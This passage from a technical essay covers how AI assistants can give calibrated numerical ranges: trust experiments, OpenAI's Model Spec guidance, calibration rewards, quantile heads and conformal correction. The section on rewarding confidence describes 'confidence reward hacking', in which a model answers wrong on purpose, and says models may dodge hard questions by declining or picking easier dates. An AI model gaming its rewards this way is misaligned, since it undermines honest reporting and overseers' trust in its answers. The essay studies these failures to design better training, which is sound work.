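| Kerr and colleagues | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

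If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that the average person who read the warning trusted the number about as much as someone at the 29th percentile of those who saw only the number. An effect of −0.15 corresponds to the 44th percentile. The two effects of ranges on trust in the source are small enough to be due to chance.

Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who hadn't considered that a figure might be uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they know. But the verbal warning also made the numbers seem much more uncertain than the range did, with effects of 0.88 and 0.43 standard deviations respectively. The range for unemployment extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, and people who read the warning couldn't tell that the likely error was so small.

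Neither form of expressing uncertainty significantly increased trust, so an assistant shouldn't expect users to trust it more for being open. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In earlier studies that van der Bles and colleagues reviewed in 2019, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### What readers notice

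Single words such as "about" may not be enough to convey uncertainty. In the third online experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" considered the figure no more uncertain than people who read "by 116,000". In the fourth experiment, which used a figure for migration from the EU to the UK, the word "around" had no clear effect either.

In the fourth experiment, participants with negative views of immigration trusted the migration figure less to begin with, but mentioning uncertainty affected them about as much as it did everyone else.

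Leaving out the central estimate seems to be a mistake. In the third experiment, giving a range of 17,000 to 215,000 after the estimate of 116,000 didn't significantly reduce trust, but giving the range alone did. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" after the estimate also reduced trust.

Readers may hardly notice how wide a range is. In the second experiment, different people saw ranges of about 2%, 5% or 10% either side of the unemployment figure. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. Each person saw only one range, so they had little basis for judging whether it was wide. An assistant could help by saying whether the range is narrow enough to settle the user's question.

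A second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, also suggests that readers don't always take in a range. It compared an estimate of the past week's daily COVID-19 deaths (555, with a range of 439 to 698) with a forecast for the following week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). People who saw the forecast's wide range rated the number no more uncertain than those who saw only "about 591". So one reason the range didn't reduce trust may be that many people ignored it.

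The estimate and the forecast affected trust similarly. This matters for a model answering from memory, because it has to forecast to answer a question about "today". However, the researchers used real figures, so the forecast's range was much wider than the estimate's, and the two effects can't be compared cleanly.

The BBC experiment tested a range on people reading the news rather than taking part in an online study. On 15 October 2019, the site randomly showed readers one of three versions of an article about unemployment, in which the rate had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range raised perceived uncertainty from 3.31 to 3.56 out of 7. Readers who saw it did not differ from readers of either other version in how much they trusted the figure or the statisticians.

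The Nuffield Foundation funded the research, and its summary, *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, recommends this last format and describes a "marked increase" in the sense of uncertainty. The increase was only a quarter of a point on the BBC site, but it was larger in the online experiments. The 1,531 people in the final sample had also chosen to take part, and about three quarters had a university degree.

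### From statisticians to chatbots

These studies attributed their numbers to official reports, civil servants or statisticians, and some presented them as news. People may react differently to numbers from a chatbot, particularly if they expect it to make things up. The participants also rated a single text, whereas someone who uses an assistant every day may learn how reliable its ranges are.

An official range usually comes from a known method, such as calculating a survey's sampling error. A model's range may have no such basis, and in most tests models' ranges have contained the true value less often than they should. If readers trust a number with a range almost as much as a number alone, they will probably do so even when the range is too narrow. The results therefore weaken the objection that ranges reduce trust, but they make calibration more important.

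Trust ratings also don't measure what people do. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by having 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw an explanation of either how important each feature of the house was or how the features would have to differ for the model to predict a different price. The explanation gave some of them single values and others ranges.

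Participants later chose, for each house, whether to rely on the AI or make their own estimate. The group shown ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group shown no explanation, while the other two groups didn't. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Relying on the AI was generally a good choice, since people tended to make larger errors on their own.

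This is only indirect evidence about ranges in an assistant's answers, because these ranges described features such as floor area, while the predicted price was still a single number. The ranges explained the model's behaviour and didn't express doubt about its answer, so it is not surprising that they increased reliance.

A more direct test would give people the four kinds of answer in the table above and a decision that depends on the number. It would record whether they searched for a newer figure and how good their decisions were. Some of the ranges would have to be wrong, because people should rely on good ranges and be wary of bad ones, and an increase in reliance alone wouldn't show whether they were doing both.

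### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 says that a model should express uncertain numbers with round figures and words such as "about" or "around", and that "when appropriate, it can also provide ranges". In one example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is a violation.

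The model should express doubt in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "If my information is up to date", and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them. By default, it can therefore give a range but should avoid stating the range's confidence level.

Giving a range without a percentage seems sensible while models' 90% ranges miss the true number too often. But ranges can get worse when the prompt doesn't name a confidence level, as happened in the QuantSightBench tests. An assistant could avoid this by working out a 90% range and leaving the percentage out of its answer.

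The experiments give less support to OpenAI's advice to use "about" and "around", because such words had little effect. However, the experiments put those words before figures that look fairly exact, such as 116,000 and 101,000. "About 11 million" may work better because the rounding also conveys uncertainty. A phrase like "if my information is up to date" is closer to the verbal warning, which reduced trust the most.

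According to the same guidance, a model should mention uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. It should weigh how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. By this rule, a borrower asking about interest rates needs to hear about the uncertainty more than someone settling an argument over dinner.

OpenAI also ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking works better for questions about capital cities than for questions about populations. An answer of 10.7 million for Portugal's population is about 6% too low, which makes it wrong for calculating output per head but close enough for many other purposes.

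The wording may have changed since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The document describes a goal that models don't always meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "a target for where we want model behavior to go" and lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among several kinds of behaviour that often need different training techniques.

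### The disclaimer on every number

A warning that an answer may be out of date is useful only if it appears more often on outdated answers than on current ones. In terms of odds,

odds that an answer is outdated, given a warning = odds before the warning × *P*(warning | outdated) / *P*(warning | current)

If an assistant warns that its answer may be outdated every time, the warning appears on current and outdated answers alike, so it doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is outdated. Suppose that 20 of an assistant's 100 answers are outdated. With a warning on all 100, the user still knows only that one in five is outdated.

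Suppose the assistant warns about 30 answers, including 16 of the 20 outdated ones. An answer with a warning then has a 53% chance of being outdated, compared with about 6% for an answer without one. The user can tell which answers to check and which are probably current.

A person who has never heard of knowledge cutoffs can learn something from a blanket disclaimer, but only the first time. ChatGPT already displays a general notice to check important facts, so repeating it in each answer adds nothing.

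A reference date stays informative even when an assistant attaches one to every figure, because the date varies from figure to figure. A phrase like "at the end of 2024" is also shorter than most disclaimers.

Removing disclaimers helps only if the useful ones stay. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". This should make answers easier to read, but the model could give fewer caveats and still leave them off the answers that need them.

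### False precision in copied digits

An assistant that searches can copy more digits than the source can support, as happens in one of the OpenAI guidance's examples of a good answer. Asked for Paraguay's population, the model searches and replies that it was "approximately 6,972,807" as of 8 January 2025, citing the website Worldometer and United Nations data. The example of a bad answer gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as the current population. The guidance criticizes this answer because the model's knowledge is probably out of date.

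It is odd to put "approximately" before a figure given to the last person. A country of 7 million that grows by 1% a year adds about 190 people a day, so the last three digits would be out of date within a week even if the estimate had been perfect. The date, 8 January 2025, is also too exact, because nobody counted Paraguay's population that day.

The two figures differ by 863,163, or 14% of the census count. They are at most about three years apart, so growth alone could explain the gap only if the population had grown by at least 4.5% a year, and very few countries grow that fast. Most of the gap must come from differences in how the two sources estimate the population, which is a larger problem than the census figure's age.

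A better answer would be "about 7 million in early 2025, according to estimates based on UN data, although the 2022 census counted only 6.1 million". This is less exact than either answer in the example, but it shows the user how much the sources differ.

Exact digits are useful when quoting a published figure because they can show which release it came from. Someone who searches for 10,749,635 may well find the Portuguese release of June 2025 and see what has replaced it, which they couldn't do with "about 10.7 million". An assistant can give the published count in full, with its date and source, and round its own estimate for today to 11 million.

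## Training models to give better intervals

Careful wording can't fix a range that is too narrow. Developers can try to train models to give better ranges, but the result depends heavily on what the training rewards. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Why rewarding correct answers leads to guessing

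For questions with a known answer, the usual reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same as a mistake. If a model has a 5% chance of naming a country's exact population, guessing gets an average reward of 0.05 and declining gets 0, so the model learns to guess. A range also gets 0 if the grading program accepts only the exact figure. If the program accepts any range that contains the figure, the model gets the most reward by always giving a very wide one, such as "between zero and eight billion".

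Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA test. Each came with several paragraphs of text, but the researchers had often removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. After training with the usual reward, the model got 63% of the questions right, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. Those two numbers add up to 100, and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so it evidently gave a confidence near 100% on almost every question.

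A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. This teaches a model when to answer, but not how wide a range to give.

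### Why the interval score rewards honest ranges

The interval score, which Epstein and colleagues used to grade models' ranges, can also serve as a reward if training makes it as low as possible. Write *l* and *u* for the bounds, *T* for the true value and *a* for 1 minus the nominal level, so 0.1 for a 90% interval. The average score is then

*E* = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*a*) × average of max(*l* − *T*, 0) + (2/*a*) × average of max(*T* − *u*, 0)

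Raising the upper bound by a small amount adds the same amount to the width. It also reduces the penalty by 2/*a* times that amount, but only when the truth lies above the bound. The derivative is therefore

d*E*/d*u* = 1 − (2/*a*) × *P*(*T* > *u*)

and setting it to zero gives *P*(*T* > *u*) = *a*/2. For a 90% interval, the best upper bound leaves a 5% chance that the truth is higher. If the chance is greater than 5%, raising the bound improves the score, and if it is smaller, raising the bound makes the score worse. The same argument puts the lower bound at the point with a 5% chance below it. A model gets its best average score by giving the true 5th and 95th percentiles of what it expects.

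The earlier population example had a central estimate of 10.3 million and a typical error of 0.17 million. With errors that follow a bell curve, the scores are:

| Range given, millions | Chance of containing the truth | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10.16 to 10.44 | 59% | 1.07 |
| 10.02 to 10.58 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 9.74 to 10.86 | 99.9% | 1.12 |

Halving the correct width costs about as much as doubling it.

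Honest ranges can still be wrong if the model confidently remembers a wrong number. But training compares the ranges with published figures, so if the model's memory is less reliable than it seems, its ranges will keep missing those figures, and the reward will favour wider ranges on similar questions.

### Quantile heads

A model can also learn percentiles directly, without first writing an answer in words. The standard method uses the *pinball loss*. For a quantile level *τ*, an estimate *q* and a true value *y*, the loss is

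*τ* × (*y* − *q*) if the truth is above the estimate

(1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if the truth is below it

At the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for an estimate that is 1 too low, but only 0.05 for one that is 1 too high. Training therefore raises the estimate until only 5% of true values lie above it. Adding the losses for the 5th and 95th percentiles and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score for a 90% range.

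Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, applied this to Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. They replaced the layer that chooses the next word with a *quantile head*, a layer that outputs 200 quantiles of a price. The inputs were descriptions of Amazon products, used cars and boats, and the model learned the logarithm of each price. They compared it with several simpler methods, including one that finds similar items in the training data and uses the spread of their prices:

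| Items | Method | Average error of the median | Calibration error | Width of 95% range, relative to the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | Quantile head | 16.9% | 0.042 | 0.92 |
| Amazon products | Similar items | 46.9% | 0.010 | 6.14 |
| Used cars | Quantile head | 6.3% | 0.054 | 0.20 |
| Used cars | Similar items | 79.7% | 0.024 | 3.90 |
| Boats | Quantile head | 21.2% | 0.076 | 1.28 |
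| Boats | Similar items | 77.7% | 0.021 | 11.33 |

The calibration error is the average gap between a quantile's level and the share of true prices below it. The similar-items method had a lower calibration error on all three datasets, but its ranges were far too wide. A typical 95% range for a $50 product would be about $307 wide, compared with $46 for the quantile head.

The quantile head also gave better single estimates than the same model trained to output one price, which missed by 20.8% on the Amazon products. But the result for cars may be too good, because the error fell from 19.1% with 100,000 training examples to 6.3% with 350,000. A drop that steep could mean that some cars appeared in both the training and test data, since sellers often repost their listings.

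Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given 512 examples in its prompt but no special training, missed the Amazon prices by 38.5%. Some of the listings in the study were five to ten years old, and Vedula and colleagues didn't examine how their age affected the prompted models. Part of Claude's error may therefore be due to price drift, if it estimated recent prices for old listings.

In Vedula and colleagues' design, all 200 quantiles come from a single summary of the text. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds 99 special tokens to the end of the text, one for each percentile, so that each can draw on different parts of it. It also gives the model eight similar items with their known prices. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average error on Airbnb prices fell from 30.3% to 27.8% with the similar items, and to 26.9%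 with the tokens as well. On a smaller dataset of how long questions on the programming site Stack Overflow wait for an answer, the error fell from 267% to 99% and then 84% with the same two additions. For a national statistic, the similar items might be past values of the same series or figures for neighbouring countries.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the pinball loss gave much wider ranges than another training method, though this may not be a drawback for statistics. Each Airbnb listing had several monthly prices, so the other method could train the model to match the percentiles of those prices. This gave 95% ranges with an average width of 3.6% of the median price, by the paper's formula. The pinball loss gave ranges of about 150%, which they call impractical.

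But the narrow ranges came with estimates that were off by 27% on average, so they must usually have missed. They reflect how much one listing's price varies from month to month, but not the model's uncertainty about the price's general level. The pinball ranges are about as wide as errors of that size require, and they scored better on a measure of the whole distribution. An assistant recalling Portugal's population is similarly uncertain about the level. The pinball loss suits statistics like this well because they have one published value for each date and vintage.

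A quantile head is still very different from an assistant. It outputs numbers in one fixed unit instead of text, and in both studies the model received a description of the item. Neither study tested the model on the same quantity at different dates.

### Reading a range from a model's activations

Measuring the spread of a model's repeated answers is slow and takes a lot of compute. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested whether the spread can be predicted from the model's activations before it writes the first digit.

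Researchers gave Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, a series of numbers and sampled 100 predictions of the next one. They then used the pinball loss to train a small separate network, called a probe, to estimate seven quantiles of those 100 predictions from the activations in the model's last eight layers. For each quantile, the probe first estimated a power of ten and then a value at that scale.

On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's sampled answers. On real series, such as daily births in the United States, the share was 88.5% when the probe had trained on other parts of the same datasets, 82.1% when it was tested on datasets it hadn't seen, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

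These percentages measure agreement with the model's own answers, not with the truth. Claude Sonnet 3.5's repeated answers about past inflation agreed closely even when they were all too high, so a perfect probe would have given a narrow, wrong range. This version of the method therefore reduces the computation needed for sampling but doesn't improve the ranges' calibration. Training the probe on published values might improve it. Elbadry and colleagues' classifier could often detect from activations whether a fact had changed since the cutoff, which suggests that activations contain useful information for this. Like that classifier, the probe needs access to the activations.

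### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' own remedy for guessing is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, and the reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states exactly that, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². Any other stated confidence earns less, and an answer more likely to be right earns more. The model therefore has no reason to trade accuracy for calibration.

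The results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA were as follows. The gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Gap, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Gap, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

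RLCR almost eliminated the gap on the kind of question it trained on, with little loss of accuracy. The six other tests are a better guide to what an assistant would gain, because they include two sets of factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. On those six tests, RLCR roughly halved the gap, to 21 points, which is still large.

The reward doesn't work for ranges unless it also penalizes width, as the interval score does. If a range counts as correct whenever it contains the true value, a model can answer "between zero and eight billion" with 100% confidence and earn the maximum reward every time.

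Tan and colleagues show that changing the confidence term can also reward a model for giving a wrong answer on purpose. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Under RLCR, an honest attempt scores 0.09 on average. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared error, the same attempt scores −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence scores about 0. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking* and found that it can occur on practical datasets. They also designed rewards that favour overconfidence or underconfidence, and the models they trained tended to become overconfident or underconfident to match. Favouring underconfidence might be useful for an assistant whose ranges are usually too narrow.

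A model can't improve its interval score by deliberately missing the true value, but it may still avoid hard questions by declining to answer or by choosing an easier date. The score is always a penalty, so if declining carries no penalty, the best policy is to decline every time. If the model may choose which date to answer for, it can pick an older one that its training data covers better. Training has to fix the date and set a penalty for declining.

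*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends RLCR to several answers at once. The model gives three answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, this training reduced the gap for a Qwen3-8B model's first answer to 1 point, compared with 34 points for a model trained to give one answer and rewarded only for correctness.

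The three-answer method worked less well on hard HotpotQA questions with missing text. The gap for the first answer was 31 points, compared with 13 for RLCR with a single answer. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A model that divides its confidence among a few population ranges could make the same mistake. If it put 100% on ranges between 10.5 and 11.1 million for Portugal, it would give the new count of 11.42 million no chance.

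### Rewarding the spread of several guesses

Rewarding each of a model's repeated answers for being close to the truth tends to make them all alike, which hides the model's uncertainty. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead reward the answers as a group:

group reward = −(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between guesses)

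This is the negative of the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which measures the quality of a whole distribution much as the interval score does for a range. The reward for each guess is then the amount by which it improves the group's score.

In Park and colleagues' example, the truth is 5 and the guesses are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error ranks the 8 last. But the group scores −0.89 with all three guesses and −1.25 without the 8, so the 8 gets a reward of 0.36. The 4 also gets 0.36, while the 3 gets only 0.11 because it adds little to what the 4 provides. The method therefore keeps guesses on both sides of the truth.

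The researchers trained small Qwen models to predict values in an artificial dataset, the running time and memory use of computer programs, and chemical properties such as solubility. The coverage of 90% intervals built from the models' guesses was off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 points after ordinary training on examples and 42 points when each guess earned a reward based on its squared error. Coverage can exceed the 90% target by at most 10 points, so an average error of 42 points must come mainly from intervals that were too narrow and contained the truth only about half the time.

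Park and colleagues corrected the variance of every method's guesses in the same way before measuring coverage, so the figure of 0.03 doesn't show how good the intervals were straight after training. But the correction makes the comparison more informative, because the group reward can't have done better simply by spreading out all the guesses. The reward probably led the model to vary its guesses more on inputs that were harder for it. If a model gives the same guess every time, rescaling can't widen the range, which may explain the figure of 0.42.

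In the same study, quantile heads did worse than the group reward at ranking programs by running time and at predicting one of the molecular properties. This seems to conflict with Vedula and colleagues' results, but they had up to 500,000 training examples, while the program data had 6,000. A new head starts with random weights, so it probably needs many examples.

Park and colleagues describe their tasks as non-temporal. The input contains the program or molecule itself, and the answer doesn't change with the date. An assistant recalling a statistic has neither advantage, and it would also have to produce many guesses for each question.

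### Whether the choice of scoring rule matters

Many scoring rules reward honesty in theory. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five of them by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model saw only articles from before each question's cutoff, and the outcome became known 7 to 90 days later. On 965 other questions, the results were:

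| Rule used as the reward | Average squared error | Gap between confidence and outcomes, points |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 11.0 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 |
| Squared error (Brier) | 0.165 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 |
| Beta(2,8), stressing low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 |
| Beta(8,8), stressing those near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 |

Answering 28.5% every time, the share of events that happened, would give a squared error of 0.204. Training with any of the five rules improved on the untrained model, and four of the rules gave similar results. The fifth, which concentrates on probabilities near 50%, left most of the gap in place. Turtel and colleagues trained only one model per rule in the main comparison. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier training, the small differences in overall accuracy varied from run to run, so using a sensible rule seems to matter more than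 finding the best one.

The study didn't test a rule for ranges, but some of its questions resemble questions about dated statistics. One is whether US consumer prices will have risen by at least 4.0% over the year in the March 2026 report. Asking the same question for 2%, 3%, 4% and so on would give a full distribution for inflation, and adding up the squared errors over all thresholds gives the CRPS.

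How training scales the scores may matter more than the rule. Several of these studies use a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and training favours answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division pushes models towards overconfident predictions, and that predictions stay calibrated without it. *AlphaBet* (2026) also finds that the division can distort the probabilities a model learns to report.

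In the population example, dividing by the standard deviation could train the model to give ranges that are too narrow. The range of half the correct width has a much worse average score than the correct range (1.07 against 0.70), but it scores better on about 63% of questions because it usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. If the model gives just these two answers, the division turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever their size, so training would favour the narrower range. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

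### Building a training set from published statistics

No published study appears to have trained a language model to account for a statistic's age when giving a range for it. The nearest work is on forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on events whose outcomes became known after the date of the evidence the model received, but the model gave probabilities of events rather than ranges. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also deals with events and leaves numerical forecasting to an older tradition in statistics.

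Statistical offices publish enough data to build a suitable training set. One possible procedure, which nobody has tested, is:

1. Choose thousands of series with different volatility, such as populations, wages, interest rates and commodity prices. Keep every published version.
2. Estimate the model's effective cutoff for each kind of series.
3. Ask for 90% ranges for dates before and after that point.
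4. State which vintage counts as the truth, such as the figure on record 180 days after the first release.
5. Vary the age of the last figure the model could know, from a month to ten years.
6. Use the negative of the interval score as the reward.

For a model with a cutoff in February 2026, three questions about Portugal's population could be:

| Question | Figure that counts as the truth | What the range must allow for |
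|---|---|---|
| End of 2024, as published in June 2025 | 10,749,635 | Recall error |
| End of 2024, as revised in June 2026 | 11,387,222 | Recall error and revision |
| End of 2025, as published in June 2026 | 11,424,031 | Recall error, revision and drift |

A model that gives the same range for all three has not learned to tell these errors apart. Naming the vintage also keeps the answer key from changing.

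*AlphaBet* uses the outcome of one event to score forecasts made on several earlier dates, and this gave better results than training on a single date. Training could vary the age of the figures behind a range in the same way, by using one published figure for 2025 to score ranges based on figures from 2024, 2020 and 2015.

### Leaked answers, large numbers and uniform widening

The hardest part is making sure that the model hasn't already learned the answer. Telling a model to answer as if it were 2015 doesn't remove what it learned from later data, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues found with GPT-4o. If the model can reproduce the 2025 figure, training will reward it for a narrow range and teach it to widen its ranges only slightly for ten-year-old figures. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* therefore recommends recording the knowledge cutoff and testing models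 on questions that were still unresolved during training.

That leaves few examples with a long gap between a model's cutoff and the later figures. In December 2026, a model with a cutoff in February has only ten months of later figures. An older open model with a cutoff in 2022 has four years, but it would learn ranges that suit its own recall errors, not those of a newer model. Another option is to give the model ten past values of an unnamed series and ask for a value several years later. This could teach it about drift, but not about errors in its own memory.

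A model may also memorise the answers it is trained on. If it has learned Portugal's 2025 population, a narrow range on that question doesn't show that it can judge its own uncertainty. The test should use other countries and later dates. Splitting the data at random isn't enough, because one revision can change the figures for every district in a country, and those related figures could end up in both the training and test data.

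Scoring in raw units would also make the model learn mostly from the biggest countries, because a 1% error on India's population is larger than the entire population of Portugal. Taking logarithms helps, as in QuantSightBench's scoring. But Piskorz and colleagues found that logarithms alone didn't make training stable for values of very different sizes, so their probe predicts the power of ten separately. Logarithms also don't work for growth rates that are zero or negative, so for growth rates the developer could divide each error by the series' typical yearly change.

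A single currency reform could still outweigh hundreds of ordinary questions. Capping the penalty would limit the damage, but it would also favour ranges that are slightly too narrow, because the penalty would not increase for misses beyond the cap.

Finally, a model that starts out overconfident can improve its score just by making every range wider. According to the survey, rewards based only on outcomes may encourage forecasters to fall back on average frequencies, and using a standard width for every range would be a similar shortcut. Overall coverage could reach 90% even if the ranges for populations were far too wide and those for prices far too narrow. To detect this, the developer should measure coverage and width separately for each kind of series and each age. The trained model should also get a better interval score than the original model's ranges would if they were all multiplied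 by a single factor. Otherwise, it hasn't learned anything from the training about which figures are more uncertain.

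## Correcting and auditing intervals as the world changes

A developer can also adjust a model's ranges after it gives them, without changing the model. The most common method, *split conformal prediction*, requires only a set of questions with known answers, not access to the model's internals. It can bring coverage up to the nominal level even for a badly overconfident model, as long as new questions resemble the ones used for the correction, which is often not the case when numbers change over time.

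### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The version that Epstein and colleagues used works like this for 90% ranges:

1. Ask the model for ranges on *n* questions with known answers. These are the calibration questions.
2. For each one, measure how far the truth falls outside the range. If the truth is inside, the distance is negative.
3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k*, which is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
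4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance.

In symbols, with bounds *l* and *u* and true value *T*,

distance = max(*l* − *T*, *T* − *u*)

and if *d* is the distance in position *k*, the corrected range runs from *l* − *d* to *u* + *d*.

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for 90% ranges for the populations of 19 countries, then measures how far each true value falls outside its range, as a percentage of the nearest bound. Eleven ranges (58%) contain the true value. The other eight miss by 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6, 2.2, 3.0 and 7.5%. For 90% coverage, *k* is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, and the 18th smallest distance is 3.0%. The developer therefore lowers the lower bound of every new range by 3% and raises the upper bound by 3%, so a range of 10.5 to 11.0 million becomes 10.2 to 11.3 million.

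This works because, if the new question is like the others, its distance is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when sorted with the other 19. The corrected range contains the truth whenever that distance lands in the first 18 places, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of doing so. This holds even if the model is poor or its errors don't follow a bell curve. If the model is too cautious, the 18th distance is negative and the ranges shrink.

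That 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 questions the developer might have chosen. A set may contain unusually easy questions, which makes the correction too small. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the formula for this variation. With 19 calibration questions, the true coverage of the corrected ranges has a 90% chance of being between about 77% and 98%. The paper recommends around 1,000 questions, which usually puts the coverage between 88% and 92%.

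### What the correction achieved and what it cost

The correction brought all three models' coverage close to the nominal level on FermiEval's rough estimates, where 99% ranges had contained the answer about 65% of the time. Epstein and colleagues report that the average interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. Their summary reports a 54% reduction, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% level, where the score fell from 238 to 109.

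A correction can improve the score even if it makes the ranges much wider, because misses at the 99% level are penalized so heavily. Epstein and colleagues report scores but not widths. If they calibrated on all 500 of the benchmark's training questions, the 99% correction is the fifth-largest distance, because 0.99 × 501 rounds up to 496. Every range then grows at both ends by one of the model's worst errors. If that error was ten powers of ten, every corrected range would span at least twenty powers of ten.

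Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction to the width of each range instead of adding a fixed amount. They divided each estimate's distance from the truth by the width of the stated range and took a high quantile of these ratios, *q*. The corrected range was

estimate ± *q* × stated width

They did this separately for each model, effort level and source of questions, using 30% of the answers for calibration and the rest for testing. The correction raised coverage from 9–44% to close to 95% for most combinations.

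Under Hobor and colleagues' formula, the range extends *q* stated widths on each side. The ratio *q* was typically between 2 and 5, so the ranges became four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as they describe.

Ranges that wide can be of little use. An estimate of 18% with a stated range of 15 to 21% would widen to 0 to 36% with a *q* of 3 and 0 to 48% with a *q* of 5. Widening both sides equally also adds unneeded width below the estimate when estimates are usually too low, as they were on the health survey. A developer could correct the two ends separately, which would put most of the extra width above the estimate.

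Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject, but 95% ranges need at least 19, and 99% ranges need at least 99. With 15 questions, a 95% range would use the distance at position 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, rounded up to 16, but there are only 15 distances. Using the largest one guarantees only 15/16 coverage, or about 94%.

### Why drift breaks the guarantee

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new question with any calibration question wouldn't change the probabilities. This makes all 20 places in the sorted list equally likely.

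Questions about figures of different ages aren't exchangeable if the errors grow with age. Suppose a developer calibrates on figures that are one year old and then applies the correction to figures that are three years old. The table shows what happens if the correction gives exactly 90% coverage at one year, the errors follow a bell curve and the model gives equally wide ranges at both ages:

| Main source of error | Typical error at three years, compared with one year | Coverage at three years |
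|---|---|---|
| Recall and revision, as in the earlier population example | 1.14 times as large | 85% |
| Random yearly changes, as in the earlier price example | 1.73 times as large | 66% |
| A wrong trend | 3 times as large | 42% |

The correction would still work as figures aged if the model widened its own ranges by the right amount, but no published test has shown that models do this.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure in predictions of how much electricity flowed between two Australian states over two and a half years. Standard conformal prediction achieved 85.2% coverage against a target of 90%. When the researchers shuffled the same data into a random order, coverage rose to 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time.

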